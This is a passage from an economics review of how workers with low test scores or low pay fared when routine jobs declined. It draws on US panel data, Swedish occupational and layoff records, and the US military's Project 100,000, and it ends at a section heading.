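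A bigger problem is that a simulated man gets an abstract job as soon as he has the skill for it and wants it, regardless of degrees or vacancies. If a lack of degrees or vacancies kept real low scorers out of abstract work, their absence would still appear in the model as low skill or slow learning. The model also leaves out service jobs and unemployment, and Kashkarov notes that it cannot distinguish automation from the movement of jobs abroad.

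### Ranking men by their wages

Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, reached a similar conclusion by inferring ability from pay rather than test scores. He used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which has followed American families since 1968. The figures here are from the 2012 working-paper version, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, which covers male heads of household from 1976 to 2007.

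Cortes estimated the pay common to everyone in each broad occupation in a given year, adjusting for union membership, marriage, region and whether a man lived in a city. He treated the stable part of each man's remaining pay as his ability in that occupation, and sorted routine workers into fifths by it. This measure includes anything lasting that affects a man's wage, including, as Cortes notes, discrimination. The table gives the share of routine workers in each fifth who changed to another kind of job within two years, between 1990 and 2005.

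| Moved within two years | Lowest-paid fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest-paid fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To an abstract job | 12.5% | 10.3% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 21.5% |
| To a service job | 5.8% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Men in the highest-paid fifth were clearly more likely to move up, and men in the lowest-paid fifth to move into service work. The other four fifths hardly differed in how often they moved up, whereas in Kashkarov's table the share moving up rises with each step in test score. One likely reason is that wages rank men by what employers pay for in routine jobs. A good welder with ordinary reading and mathematics can rank near the top in wages, and he has more to lose by leaving. The AFQT tests reading and mathematics, which abstract jobs use more and which also help people get through college.

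Cortes found that staying in routine jobs was costly. From 1976 to the mid-2000s, pay in those jobs fell by 17 percent relative to service jobs, after adjusting for who held them. Over ten years, the wages of men who moved up grew 14 to 16 percent more than the wages of men who stayed. Men who moved into service work earned about 14 percent less than the stayers after two years, but 5 to 12 percent more after ten. So the men at the bottom of the ranking, who rarely move up quickly, did not necessarily lose by moving into service work, although they earned less for the first few years.

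Of the men in Cortes's data who moved from routine to abstract jobs, 43 percent had changed category again ten years after the starting date, mostly back to routine work. Some of these moves were only coding errors. Survey staff turn each person's description of their job into an occupation code, and if they code a warehouse supervisor as a manager one year and as a labourer the next, he seems to rise and fall without changing jobs. Cortes repeated his analysis on records from the late 1970s, when the coding was much more reliable, and again found that higher-ranked men moved up more.

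Coding errors could substantially affect the NLSY79 figures on how many men returned to routine work after moving up, because so few low scorers moved up. Suppose that survey staff wrongly coded 1 in every 100 routine workers in each test-score quartile as doing abstract work at the two-year mark. These men would make up 40 percent of the apparent movers in the lowest quartile and only 6 percent in the highest. Without them, the share of movers who returned to routine work would be about 20 percent in the lowest quartile and 18 percent in the highest, instead of 52 and 22. The lowest quartile's figures also rest on only about 50 observations, judging by the sample sizes in Kashkarov's pay comparison. The evidence that low scorers returned to routine work more often is therefore weak, but the gap in who moved up is much too large for errors of this size to explain.

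### Clerical work as a way up

Both studies treat routine jobs as one group, though a bank clerk and a lathe operator learn different things at work. Kashkarov and Artemev (2024), in *Disappearing Stepping Stones*, separated routine clerical and sales jobs from routine manual ones. They used the PSID to sort people by the kind of job they held most often in their twenties, from 31 to 50, and from 51 to 65. Of the 1,283 people who ended in abstract jobs, half had been in them throughout, 21 percent had moved up from clerical or sales work, and 11 percent from routine manual work. Among people who were outside abstract work when young, those in clerical and sales jobs were more likely than the rest to reach it later, and those in routine manual jobs were less likely.

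If clerical jobs work as a stepping stone, automating them does harm that the clerks' own wages don't show, because younger people lose a place to learn. To estimate the harm, Kashkarov and Artemev built a model in which workers gain or lose skill on the job and can only take the jobs that employers offer. The number of offers follows the number of job advertisements in the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which fell for routine work over most of 1940 to 2000. In the version that fits the data best, 14 years in abstract work raise a person's skill by 34 percent, and 14 years in clerical or sales work raise it by 19 percent. The same time in routine manual work lowers it by 20 percent, and in service work by 52 percent. They interpret this skill as a particular kind, such as reasoning with numbers or understanding long texts.

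On average, 6 percent of the simulated workers who ended in abstract jobs got there because clerical work had maintained and increased their skill. The fall in clerical openings from 1970 to 2000 kept at least 1.37 million people out of abstract jobs, leaving them in other jobs or out of work. Without that fall, the total gain in abstract workers would have been about 12 percent larger. Many people still reached abstract jobs through manual or service jobs, but they arrived with less skill. By 2000, the typical older worker in an abstract job earned about 5 percent less than they would have if clerical openings had stayed plentiful.

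The total depends heavily on the assumption that advertisements in three newspapers track job offers nationwide. The direction is more believable because it matches the career histories. Kashkarov and Artemev found that, after controlling for education, sex and race, people who entered the labour market after 1980 were less likely to reach abstract jobs than those who entered before 1975.

The two models explain similar movements in nearly opposite ways. In the model built on test scores, men learn at different speeds, and every job is open to those with the skill for it. In the stepping-stone model, men in the same kind of job gain skill at the same rate, but they start with different levels of skill and get different job offers. Each model fits its data reasonably well, but neither includes both slow learning and scarce offers, so we cannot tell from them which of the two causes kept more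 men in routine work.

### How much of the gap is ability

In *Schooling and the AFQT*, Cascio and Lewis used the NLSY79 itself to test how much schooling affects AFQT scores. States set a date by which a child must reach a certain age to start school, so two people born days apart can enter school a year apart. Cascio and Lewis compared participants with birthdays near these dates and found that extra schooling raised AFQT scores substantially. Kashkarov adjusted scores for age but not for years of school completed, so a man who left school at 16 would score lower partly because he had left. Kashkarov's quartiles therefore partly reflect schooling and family background.

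A degree can also directly help a man move up. In the PSID sample, 60 percent of men in abstract jobs had finished college, against 11 percent of men in routine jobs. Some of those routine workers were probably graduates at the start of a career, such as a salesman whose firm later made him a manager. He appears in the table as moving up, though he did not retrain. If two in five of the highest scorers in routine jobs had degrees, and 60 percent of these graduates moved up within ten years, the other high scorers would have moved up at a rate of 20 percent, still nearly four times the rate of the lowest quartile. With a larger share of graduates, the remaining gap would be smaller. Comparing men with the same schooling would show how much of the gap is due to degrees, but Kashkarov's table does not include that comparison.

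Most of the men in the table had not lost their jobs, and many had no pressing reason to learn a new one, so those who stayed in routine jobs had not necessarily tried to leave and failed. The table also omits men who lost their jobs and stopped working, because Kashkarov counted only men with a minimum of hours and earnings. Low scorers probably dropped out more often, and if so, their true chance of moving up was below 5 percent. The next section discusses Swedish records of men whose occupations shrank, which are closer to the situation of a displaced worker.

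Men with low test scores were unlikely to move up, but some men in every quartile did. Going by Kashkarov's sample sizes, the top quartile made up about a fifth of the men in routine jobs and about two fifths of those who were in abstract jobs ten years later. Nearly a third of the men who moved up came from the bottom half. An employer or training scheme that admitted only the top quartile would have turned away most of the men who moved up.

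Cortes left women out because their occupations changed for many other reasons in these decades, and he notes that the great majority of the routine workers in his sample did manual jobs. His results are therefore a weaker guide to clerical workers, many of whom are women and much of whose work current AI can do. If office work builds the skills that abstract jobs need, clerks may move up more easily than factory workers with the same scores did.

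AI may also lower the skill barrier to better jobs. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, used the NLSY79 to estimate a model in which workers differ in learning ability and AI can simplify tasks as well as take them over. In their middle scenario, the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th falls by 24 percent, mainly because less skilled people can compete for jobs that used to be beyond them. When the model allows for less skilled workers' slower uptake of AI, the ratio falls by 15 percent, and the average wage gain shrinks from 28 percent to almost nothing. These forecasts rely on language models' ratings of what AI can do to each task. In Kashkarov's model, by contrast, technology changes what employers pay for skill but never makes an abstract job easier to learn.

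## Sweden: what workers lost when their occupations shrank

In 1985 about one in eight Swedish employees worked in an occupation that was going to shrink sharply. They included typists, telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses. Economists who followed them for 28 years found that most lost little, which is the strongest evidence that workers adjust when demand for their work falls. But the lowest-paid people in each occupation lost much more. Sweden also tested nearly all its young men for military service, so other economists could check whether low scorers suffer more when they lose a job.

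### Comparing similar workers

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, used American data to identify shrinking occupations. They compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics career guide that gives the number of jobs in several hundred occupations. They counted an occupation as shrinking if it had lost more than 25 percent of its American jobs between the two editions, then matched these occupations to the ones in the Swedish census of 1985.

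American figures have two advantages as a measure of occupational decline. They separate typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew, while Swedish records after 1990 use much broader categories. They also don't change when a Swedish typist quits for her own reasons, so the measure doesn't depend on the career choices that the economists wanted to study.

The main group was 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Most of them had settled on an occupation by then, and all were still under 65 in 2013. Edin and colleagues added up what each person earned from 1986 to 2013. They compared people whose occupations shrank with people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 pay whose occupations did not. In a stricter version, they also compared people within the same broad type of occupation and the same industry, and adjusted for the handbook's 1986 forecasts,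 which removes much of the decline people could have foreseen.

The comparison would mislead if shrinking occupations had attracted less able people to begin with, so Edin and colleagues checked the military test scores of 272,350 Swedish men born between 1952 and 1959. At about 18, the men had taken tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist had also interviewed them and rated traits such as persistence and emotional stability, which economists call non-cognitive skills. Men in occupations that later shrank had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the cognitive tests than other men, or three to four IQ points. Among men with the same schooling, 1985 pay and other characteristics, the gap was a fraction of one IQ point. The gap in non-cognitive scores also shrank, but it closed fully only in the stricter version of the comparison.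 Women did not take the tests, but a similar check on parents' schooling and earnings, which covers both sexes, gave the same result.

Edin and colleagues used the scores only for this check. They did not estimate losses separately for high and low scorers.

### Small losses on average, larger ones at the bottom

People whose occupations shrank earned about 5 percent less over the 28 years than similar people in other occupations, or about 2 percent less in the stricter comparison. The loss was between 126,000 and 347,000 kronor, out of average career earnings of 6.9 million. The stricter figure is lower partly because similar occupations tend to shrink together, so the occupations being compared differed less in how much they declined. With this taken into account, each 10 percent fall in an occupation's employment, relative to other occupations, cost its workers around 1 percent of their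 career earnings.

Edin and colleagues argue that the true losses are probably even smaller. They measured losses against workers in other occupations, who probably gained from new technology. The estimates could instead be too low if people leaving shrinking occupations crowded into similar ones and held down pay there. But when they left out groups of occupations in which only some were shrinking, the estimated loss rose only slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

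Only 29 percent of the whole group still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013. People in shrinking occupations were 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed than similar people in other occupations (4.5 points in the stricter comparison). Some of those who left had stopped working rather than found a new occupation. People who stayed in a shrinking occupation did not do significantly worse than those who left it.

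Workers in shrinking occupations spent two to six months less in employment over the 28 years, out of an average of about 23 years. Unemployment accounts for about a third of the lost time and retraining for just under a tenth. The retraining figure, 5 to 11 extra days per person, covers courses run by the public employment service from 1992 onwards. Most people who changed occupation therefore did so without a state retraining course. They may have learned the new work on the job, paid for their own courses, or moved to jobs that used skills they already had, but the records do not show which. The study is good evidence that workers found other ways to earn a living, but weaker evidence that they learned very different work.

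Outcomes differed greatly between the best-paid and worst-paid people within each occupation, which the averages don't show. The table combines Edin and colleagues' estimates for each third of the 1985 pay ranking. Each range runs from the stricter comparison to the simpler one.

| Pay rank within the 1985 occupation | Change in career earnings (thousand kronor) | Change in years of employment |
|---|---|---|
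| Lowest third | −448 to −665 | −1.2 to −1.4 |
| Middle third | −98 to −323 | 0 to −0.3 |
| Highest third | +137 to −91 | +0.5 to +0.2 |

The lowest third lost 8 to 11 percent of career earnings. Unemployment and state retraining account for only 22 percent of their lost employment. The rest may be job search without benefits, private training or time outside the labour force, but Edin and colleagues had no data on these.

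The lowest-paid third were not necessarily the least able third, because the ranking uses annual earnings in 1985. The lowest-paid typists include poor typists, but also people who worked part-time or for only part of the year, people new to the job and people in badly paying firms. When Edin and colleagues ranked everyone again after adjusting for sex, age and county, the losses at the bottom were only slightly smaller. The adjusted ranking still reflects differences in hours and employers, so a slow learner on overtime might have ranked above a quick learner with a small part-time job.

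### Why the best typists did not lose most

The standard theory of occupational choice, which the economist A. D. Roy set out in 1951, predicts the opposite pattern. Edin and colleagues explain the prediction with two occupations, typist and cashier. Each person has some level of skill in each job and takes the one that pays them more. Then demand for typing falls, and typists' pay falls with it. The worst typists must be even worse cashiers, or they would have become cashiers, but they earned so little that they don't have much to lose. Some of the best typists would also be good cashiers, but many would be mediocre or bad ones. Those typists either stay and take the whole pay cut or leave and give up their large advantage in typing.

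This example uses the values from the diagrams of Edin and colleagues, multiplied by 100. Typing skill and cashier skill each run from 0 to 100 and are unrelated. Workers earn a basic amount plus their skill in the job, and typists' pay falls by 50. A typist with a typing skill of 50 must have a cashier skill between 0 and 50, while a typist with a typing skill of 100 could have any cashier skill.

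| | Typist with skill 50 | Typist with skill 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is free | All switch, average loss 25 | Half switch, average loss 37.5 |
| Switching costs 100 minus cashier skill | None switch, loss 50 | A quarter switch, average loss 44 |

The better typist loses more than the weaker one when switching is free, and also when everyone faces the same switching cost. The weaker typist loses more when the cost is lower for people who are better at the new job, as in the bottom row. A weak typist is also a weak cashier and so faces a high switching cost, while some of the best typists can move cheaply into a job they will do well. This fits what happened in Sweden, where the lowest-paid lost most.

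Edin and colleagues also add random job loss to the model. In this version, low earners change occupation because they lose their jobs and high earners because they have better options, so middle earners are the most likely to stay. The Swedish data give this prediction some support, although the estimate for the highest third is imprecise and the pattern among low earners weakens under the second ranking.

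In this model, workers lose time when they switch occupations. Edin and colleagues suggest that people who would do well in a new occupation find a job in it sooner. But the same pattern would appear if weaker workers took longer to learn the new job, or if employers preferred applicants with better records. The economists modelled switching this way because it matches their findings, so the model can't show whether slow learning is why low earners lost more.

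### Generalists and specialists

The other jobs a worker could do matter in any version of the model, and Ek (2025) tried to measure them in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*. He used Swedish records on men employed between 1997 and 2001, including their military test scores, education, age, region and years of experience in each industry. He sorted the men with decision trees, a machine learning method that repeatedly splits people into smaller groups, each time by the characteristic that best separates their occupations. This gave him groups of similar men and the share of each group that worked in each occupation.

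If many men like a given machine operator drive lorries or build houses, he could probably do so too. Ek calls the share of similar men who work in non-routine occupations other than the man's own *ρ*, and defines

specialisation = −ln(*ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

Under the assumptions of his model, the index equals the average advantage of a man's present occupation over his best non-routine alternative, counting pay and everything else he values in a job. If nine in ten similar men work in other non-routine occupations, the index is about 1.05. If half do, it is 1.4, and if one in ten does, it is 2.6. Men with a low index are generalists and men with a high one are specialists.

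Ek followed men in low- and middle-skilled jobs for up to twelve years, while routine occupations declined. Almost half of the most generalist fifth in routine occupations moved to a non-routine one. The most specialised fifth were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to leave their occupation. Generalists who started in routine jobs had about the same wage growth as similar men who started in non-routine jobs. Among the most specialised, wage growth over the decade was about 4 percent lower in routine jobs than in non-routine ones. Specialisation made almost no difference to whether men were still employed at the end. Like the German machinists who could not program, the Swedish specialists mostly kept working, but their wages grew more slowly.

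Staying was often sensible. Specialists initially earned 4 to 6 percent more than generalists with similar characteristics, so they had more to lose by leaving.

In routine jobs, men with higher scores on the military tests were less specialised, so low scorers had fewer good alternatives. But test scores seem to explain little of the specialists' losses. Education and experience in manufacturing or construction predicted a man's occupation far better than the scores did. When Ek allowed age and industry experience to affect routine and non-routine workers differently, the extra loss among routine specialists fell by about half and was no longer statistically clear. Doing the same with the test scores barely changed it. Long experience in one industry therefore seems to have tied these men to their jobs more than low ability did.

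The workers who lost most were relatively well paid in Ek's study and badly paid in that of Edin and colleagues. Both findings can hold because the studies rank workers differently. Edin and colleagues rank them by pay compared with others in the same occupation, while Ek ranks them by specialisation, or how much better their present job is than their alternatives. A worker can fare badly on both measures, with low pay in a routine job and nothing better to move to.

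### Losing a job, by test score

Most of the people in these two studies left their occupation gradually or not at all. Seim (2012), in *Job Displacement and Labor Market Outcomes by Skill Level*, studied men who lost their jobs outright. Swedish employers who lay off five or more people at once must send a list of the workers' names to the public employment service. Seim matched the lists for 2002 to 2004 with tax records and military test scores.

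Among men at the same workplace, those who scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive ability were one percentage point less likely to lose their jobs. About 17 percent of the men in this part of the study lost theirs. Non-cognitive scores mattered about as much. Younger men were at greater risk than older men, probably because Swedish law requires employers to lay off the most recent hires first.

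To measure the cost of job loss, Seim studied only layoffs that affected more than 80 percent of a workplace's eligible staff, because employers then had little choice about whom to dismiss. A year later the men earned 23 percent less than they otherwise would have, and after seven years they still earned 15 percent less. Two years after the layoff, men in the lowest quarter of cognitive scores and men in the highest quarter had each lost about 23 percent of their earnings. Non-cognitive scores made no clear difference either. The published version, *On the incidence and effects of job displacement* (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

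The estimates are based on only 2,703 men who lost their jobs. They rule out a very large effect of cognitive ability, but not a difference of about 5 percent of average annual pay, in either direction, for each standard deviation of cognitive score. Age mattered much more. Annual earnings immediately fell by about 28,000 kronor for men aged 25 to 34 and by about 75,000 for men aged 45 to 54.

Seim also found that men with high cognitive scores more often started adult secondary school or university, while men with low scores more often took job training from the employment service. The high scorers' studies did not help their earnings recover any faster within the seven years. Different men chose each route and most men in both groups took neither, so this doesn't show that the two routes work equally well.

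After the Cold War, Sweden closed military bases in several rounds for reasons unrelated to how well the staff worked, which makes the closures a cleaner test of how job loss affects workers. *Who recovers from a job loss?* (Dahlberg, Martén and Öckert, 2021) compares staff aged 25 to 45 at closed bases with staff at bases that stayed open. In the year after the government announced a closure, staff at the closed bases spent 34 more days registered as unemployed. Towards the end of the following decade, the gap was still 7 to 9 days a year, and they earned about 5 percent less.

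Men in the upper half for non-cognitive scores had 15 fewer extra days of unemployment in that first year than men in the lower half, and about 9 fewer at the end of the period. A high cognitive score helped about as much at first, but the advantage faded. Dahlberg and colleagues found no reliable difference in earnings by either score. Fifteen days is about 4 percent of a year, so an effect of that size on annual pay would be hard to detect among some 2,900 staff at the closed bases.

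These bases provide limited evidence about low ability for two reasons. The armed forces offered military staff a post at another base, and at the closed bases higher scorers were more likely to still work for the armed forces nine years later. Part of their advantage therefore came from keeping the same employer rather than from learning new work. The staff were also a select group. Judging by the averages that Dahlberg and colleagues report, even the lower-scoring half probably scored around the national average or above. The study therefore compares average men with able ones and provides little evidence about men in, say, the bottom fifth.

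Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, studied far more cases, about 180,000 workers who lost their jobs when 21,000 workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. On average, workers lost 24 percent of their earnings in the first year and 8 percent in the tenth. Using machine learning to predict who would lose most, they found that the worst-hit tenth lost almost half their pay and the least affected tenth about 6 percent. They did not compare workers' military test scores, so they can't separate ability from schooling.

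Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less educated workers lost more at every age. Yet in nearly every group of similar age and schooling, the method could identify a quarter of workers who lost more than 30 percent and another quarter who lost less than 15. Much of the difference came from the workplace, the industry and the local labour market. Athey and colleagues found that the two characteristics that best identified the people likely to lose most were being older and working in a routine occupation. The worst-hit people lost mostly by not working, rather than by taking worse-paid jobs, and they were no more likely than others to switch industry.

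Low scorers in Sweden were more likely to lose their jobs and, at the military bases, took longer to find work again. Neither study with test scores found that they lost a larger share of their pay. Among American men in routine jobs, by contrast, the chance of reaching an abstract job rose steeply with AFQT score. The Swedish studies, however, measured whether workers got back to where they had been, and someone can recover old earnings in a similar job without learning abstract work.

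### How far Swedish institutions explain the small losses

Sweden spends heavily on helping people who lose their jobs, and its unions have generally accepted new technology in return for higher wages and help for the workers it displaces. SNS (2023), a Swedish policy research centre, concluded that losing a job is less dramatic in Sweden than in many other OECD countries, though older, low-skilled people who lose factory jobs in thinly populated areas have a hard time. Edin and colleagues cite evidence that Swedish retraining programmes raise earnings, and think the programmes may have helped keep workers' losses modest.

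State retraining courses cannot explain much of the result, because workers in shrinking occupations spent so little extra time on them. Unemployment benefits cannot explain it directly either, because Edin and colleagues measured pre-tax earnings from work, which do not include benefits. At the closed military bases, Dahlberg and colleagues found that earnings fell while disposable income held up, and they credit the safety net for the difference. Benefits can still affect earnings indirectly, by giving people time to find a job that suits them.

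In an earlier version of their study, Edin and colleagues also followed American workers and found similarly modest average losses, though the estimates were less precise. The United States spends far less than Sweden on retraining and job-search help, so Swedish policy is unlikely to be the main reason losses in Sweden were modest.

The slow pace of decline is a more likely explanation. Over thirty years, employers can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who retire or leave, without dismissing most of the staff. A workplace closure leaves no time for this. If the average loss that Athey and colleagues found shrank steadily from 24 percent in the first year to 8 percent in the tenth, a closure cost workers about 18 months' pay within ten years. Working in a shrinking occupation cost them between 6 and 18 months' pay, spread over 28 years.

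## The US military: training men with low test scores

Few of the Swedish workers took long courses, so their records provide little evidence of what low scorers can learn with time and funding. The US military came much closer to testing this. From October 1966 to December 1971 it admitted 341,127 men whom it would previously have rejected, nine in ten of them because of low test scores. It paid them while they trained, let many who failed a course repeat it, and gave them a job at the end. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, named the programme Project 100,000 after the number of men he wanted to admit each year. Warne (2026) calls it the largest intervention related to IQ ever carried out in *Reassessing Project 100,000*, a review of the scattered research on the programme.

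### Whom the military admitted

The military sorts AFQT percentiles into categories from I (highest) to V (lowest). The table uses Warne's figures. The last column covers only the men who entered under the lowered test standards.

| AFQT category | Equivalent IQ | Percentile | Share of Project 100,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 122 and above | 93–99 | |
| II | 106–121 | 65–92 | 0.2% (I to III together) |
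| IIIA | 100–105 | 50–64 | |
| IIIB | 93–99 | 31–49 | |
| IVA | 88–92 | 21–30 | 2.4% |
| IVB | 85–87 | 16–20 | 31.9% |
| IVC | 81–84 | 10–15 | 61.9% |
| V | 80 and below | 1–9 | 3.6% |

The median IQ of the Project 100,000 men was 83, about the 13th percentile. Other soldiers called them "McNamara's morons", and some accounts make them sound less able than they were. For example, *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps* (Dawson, 1995) prints a conversion table in which Category IV starts at an IQ of 70. But Category IV starts at the 10th percentile, an IQ of about 81, so Warne's range is right. Congress had barred Category V from service in 1948, and the few men from that group got in because an examiner thought they could do better than their scores suggested.

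The men were 20 years old on average. Nearly 45 percent had been unemployed, 37 percent were Black (compared with 11 percent of all Americans), and just under half had finished high school. They had completed 10.7 years of school on average, but the typical man read at the level of an 11- or 12-year-old.

Some of them were probably more able than their scores suggested. A few are thought to have failed on purpose to avoid the draft, and there are claims that Navy and Air Force recruiters coached bright men to score badly to fill their quotas with people who would be easy to train. Nobody knows how many such men there were. If there were many, the results below are too favourable.

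### An anti-poverty programme in the middle of a war

McNamara thought the tests underrated poor men, who he said were "not brain-poor at birth". He expected them to learn marketable skills with good teaching and less reading, and to use those skills in civilian life. He had first proposed a separate training scheme, the Special Training and Enlistment Program, but the Senate rejected it after the House approved it, partly because of the cost (Cunning 2026, *The Making of a Militarized War on Poverty*). McNamara then lowered the entry standards on his own authority and used the services' existing training budgets.

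The project's men mostly took the same courses as everyone else, with more chances to repeat them. Instructors simplified manuals and replaced some reading with practice, which also helped higher scorers. All the services except the Marine Corps ran remedial reading classes, and between 15 and 36 percent of the project's men in those services attended. The classes lasted from a few weeks to a few months and aimed at a fifth- or sixth-grade reading level, which more than 80 percent reached. But the men who took them did little better in their jobs later. Three to eight weeks is very little time for someone who has spent a decade in school without learning to read well, so we can't infer from this result what a year of teaching would have done.

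Researchers at HumRRO, which did training research for the Army, warned in 1969 that when fast and slow learners trained together, the more able trainees might become bored and perform worse as the number of low scorers grew.

Cunning argues that the war defeated the programme's purpose. Commanders wanted men quickly, and combat jobs needed the least classroom teaching, so the services sent many of the new men into them. Warne reports that 34 percent of the project's soldiers were in combat-related Army jobs, and Cunning reports 45 percent in combat forces across all the services. By either figure, a large minority learned work that has no civilian equivalent.

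### Most men passed, in easy jobs

The next table compares the project's men with other recruits who served at about the same time.

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Other recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training, to mid-1969 | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Repeated part of basic training | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Passed the job training that followed | 90% | 96% |
| Failed basic training, July 1969 to June 1970 | 12.4% | 4.4% |
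| Reached at least the fourth enlisted rank in 19–24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |
| Received a minor punishment in 22–24 months | 13.4% | 8.2% |

Multiplying the pass rates for basic training and the first job course gives a combined pass rate of about 85% for the project's men and about 94% for the others. Instructors assigned men who failed a job course to a different job and trained them again, so the share who eventually completed training was higher.

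These rates are high partly because the jobs were easy to learn. Typical Army assignments were cook, supply clerk, vehicle mechanic and field telephone lineman. The services knew from earlier research that few men in Category IV passed the harder courses, and they wanted to keep higher scorers free for complex work.

Pass rates also depend on how badly an employer needs people. The failure rate in basic training more than doubled after June 1969, when the United States had begun to withdraw from Vietnam and needed fewer men. The test standards had not changed, but officers who had to cut men often chose those in Category IV first. Civilian employers presumably make similar choices.

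### Thirty men and an airframe course

The Navy tried harder than anyone to teach the project's men a skilled trade. It picked 30 men with IQs between 85 and 90, near the top of the project's range, and put them through three courses in repairing airframes, the bodies of aircraft. The first two courses were abstract and the last was mostly practical. The Navy expected the men to get through the theory with extra help and then do well in the practical work.

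A third of the low-scoring men had to repeat the first course, and more than 85 percent had to repeat each of the other two. Six men failed the last course, a failure rate of 20 percent compared with the usual 1.2 percent. On some tests of job knowledge, they scored more than two standard deviations below ordinary trainees, whose average IQ was about 110. On ratings of practical work such as shaping metal, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. After seven months on the job, their supervisors rated them 0.8 standard deviations lower than their colleagues, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

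Warne reads this as an example of the limits that IQ places on people, since the men struggled despite all the help. But 24 of the 30 finished. The course is good evidence that low scorers take longer to learn skilled work, though it doesn't show that they can't learn it. An employer who had to pay for nearly every stage twice, and then got a weaker mechanic, might still decide against training them.

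The experiment was very small, and the men were in their first job, but it is one of the few cases where someone gave slow learners the extra time and covered the whole cost.

### Catching up on the job

The Army followed up with a larger study of tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks. The researchers measured performance with supervisors' ratings, a test of job knowledge and a practical test. According to the National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994), they broke each task in the practical test into steps, and a former sergeant or corporal marked every step right or wrong as each man did the task with real equipment.

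Just after training, men in Categories I to III did better than men in Category IV on the practical tests in all four jobs. Category IV tank crewmen and cooks caught up only after five years or more, and Category IV repairmen and supply specialists never did. The gap in job knowledge never closed in any of the four jobs. Most men in every category nevertheless got satisfactory ratings from their supervisors.

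The difference between the two kinds of test makes sense. A cook who has made the same meals for five years can be as good at making them as anyone, but job knowledge matters when something unusual happens, such as a fault that a repairman has not seen before. A displaced worker might therefore catch up in time in a routine job, though routine jobs are also the easiest to automate. In a job where unusual problems are common, the worker might stay behind.

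The researchers compared men who had served for different lengths of time, rather than following the same men for five years. Because they published their first results in 1971, the men with five years' service must have joined before Project 100,000 or just as it began, when standards were higher. The Army had also agreed to keep these men. Warne reports that the researchers thought such selection was unlikely to explain the results. Still, it is hard to say how the project's own men would have done after five years, because so few stayed. Only 32 percent of those in the Army met the standards for a second term, and a quarter of those who qualified took one.

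The men who stayed did well, though they were a very select group. In 1983 there were 8,262 of the project's men still in uniform, and nearly a fifth of them had reached ranks in which they supervised dozens or hundreds of people.

### The test-scoring error

In 1976 the military introduced a new version of its entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which includes the AFQT. An error in the formula for converting raw marks into percentiles inflated the scores of people near the bottom, so the military admitted even more low scorers. It did not report the error to Congress until 1980.

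Warne cites a count of 423,590 people in Categories IV and V whom the military admitted by mistake. The National Research Council, using reports from 1980, puts the number who would not normally have qualified at about 250,000. Officials had believed that only a small share of recruits came from Category IV, but after they corrected the scores, the share was 35 percent for the whole military and 50 percent for the Army. Warne says that ability and performance in the forces visibly declined in these years, but not during Project 100,000. In 1981 Congress capped Category IV at 20 percent of new recruits.

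The error also embarrassed the military, because it could not say how much a recruit's score mattered for his work. By 1980 ASVAB scores had only a weak relationship with results in training schools, partly because the Army needed people so badly that it practically forced its schools to pass everybody. This is another reason not to put much weight on pass rates.

The Defense Department responded with one of the largest studies of job performance ever made. It gave practical tests to more than 15,000 first-term troops in 25 jobs across all the services. Troops in Categories I and II outscored those in Category IV by about half a standard deviation, so the average person in Category IV matched or outscored roughly three in ten of the top group. Troops in Category IV with three years' service scored about the same as those with one year's service in Category IIIA, the group with aptitude scores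 just above the national average. The gap narrowed over the first term but didn't close.

A gap of half a standard deviation is moderate, and much smaller than the gap in job knowledge after the airframe course. Other analysts had found a bigger gap on the earlier practical test for tank crewmen, which over 80 percent of men in the top two categories could pass, compared with about 55 percent of those in Category IV.

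### Two follow-ups that disagree

McNamara had hoped that the men would do better in civilian life. *Impact of military service on low aptitude men* (Beusse, 1974) compared 24-year-old veterans from Category IVC with similar men who had not served. In both groups, 82 percent had full-time jobs. Veterans earned 7.5 percent more than non-veterans among high school graduates and 12.8 percent more among the rest. The earnings advantage was larger for veterans with somewhat higher scores. Veterans who had been in combat jobs earned about 4 percent less than other veterans, which is consistent with their skills being harder to use elsewhere.

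A second follow-up, in 1986 and 1987, had the opposite result. Laurence and Ramsberger, who studied both Project 100,000 and the scoring error, found that 16 percent of the project's veterans were unemployed, compared with 3 percent of non-veterans. Veterans who worked full-time earned 28 percent less per hour. Only 42 percent of veterans had taken training courses outside college, compared with 68 percent of non-veterans. Still, about half of the veterans said that service had helped them, mostly through maturity, training and discipline, while 14 percent said it had harmed them.

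Both results could be right. The men in the first group were 24, and those in the second were in their late thirties. A young man with two years of steady work may start ahead of a similar man without it, then fall behind as the other man gains experience and takes courses.

Neither study shows what military service caused, because nobody assigned men to serve at random, and over half of the project's men had volunteered. Volunteers may have had worse prospects at home than men with the same scores who did not volunteer, which would make service look less helpful than it was. The services also turned away some low scorers for poor health or criminal records, which would make the non-veterans look worse. The 13-point gap in unemployment is large, but researchers have no good way to tell how much of it came from service and how much from differences between the men who joined and those who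 did not.

The men who most needed civilian skills also made little use of the help available. In 1967 McNamara set up Project Transition, which offered counselling, courses and job placement to men with one to six months left to serve, and gave priority to those from combat units. Cunning reports that when the Army surveyed men in Vietnam for a trial run, it found five volunteers.

### Warne against Sticht

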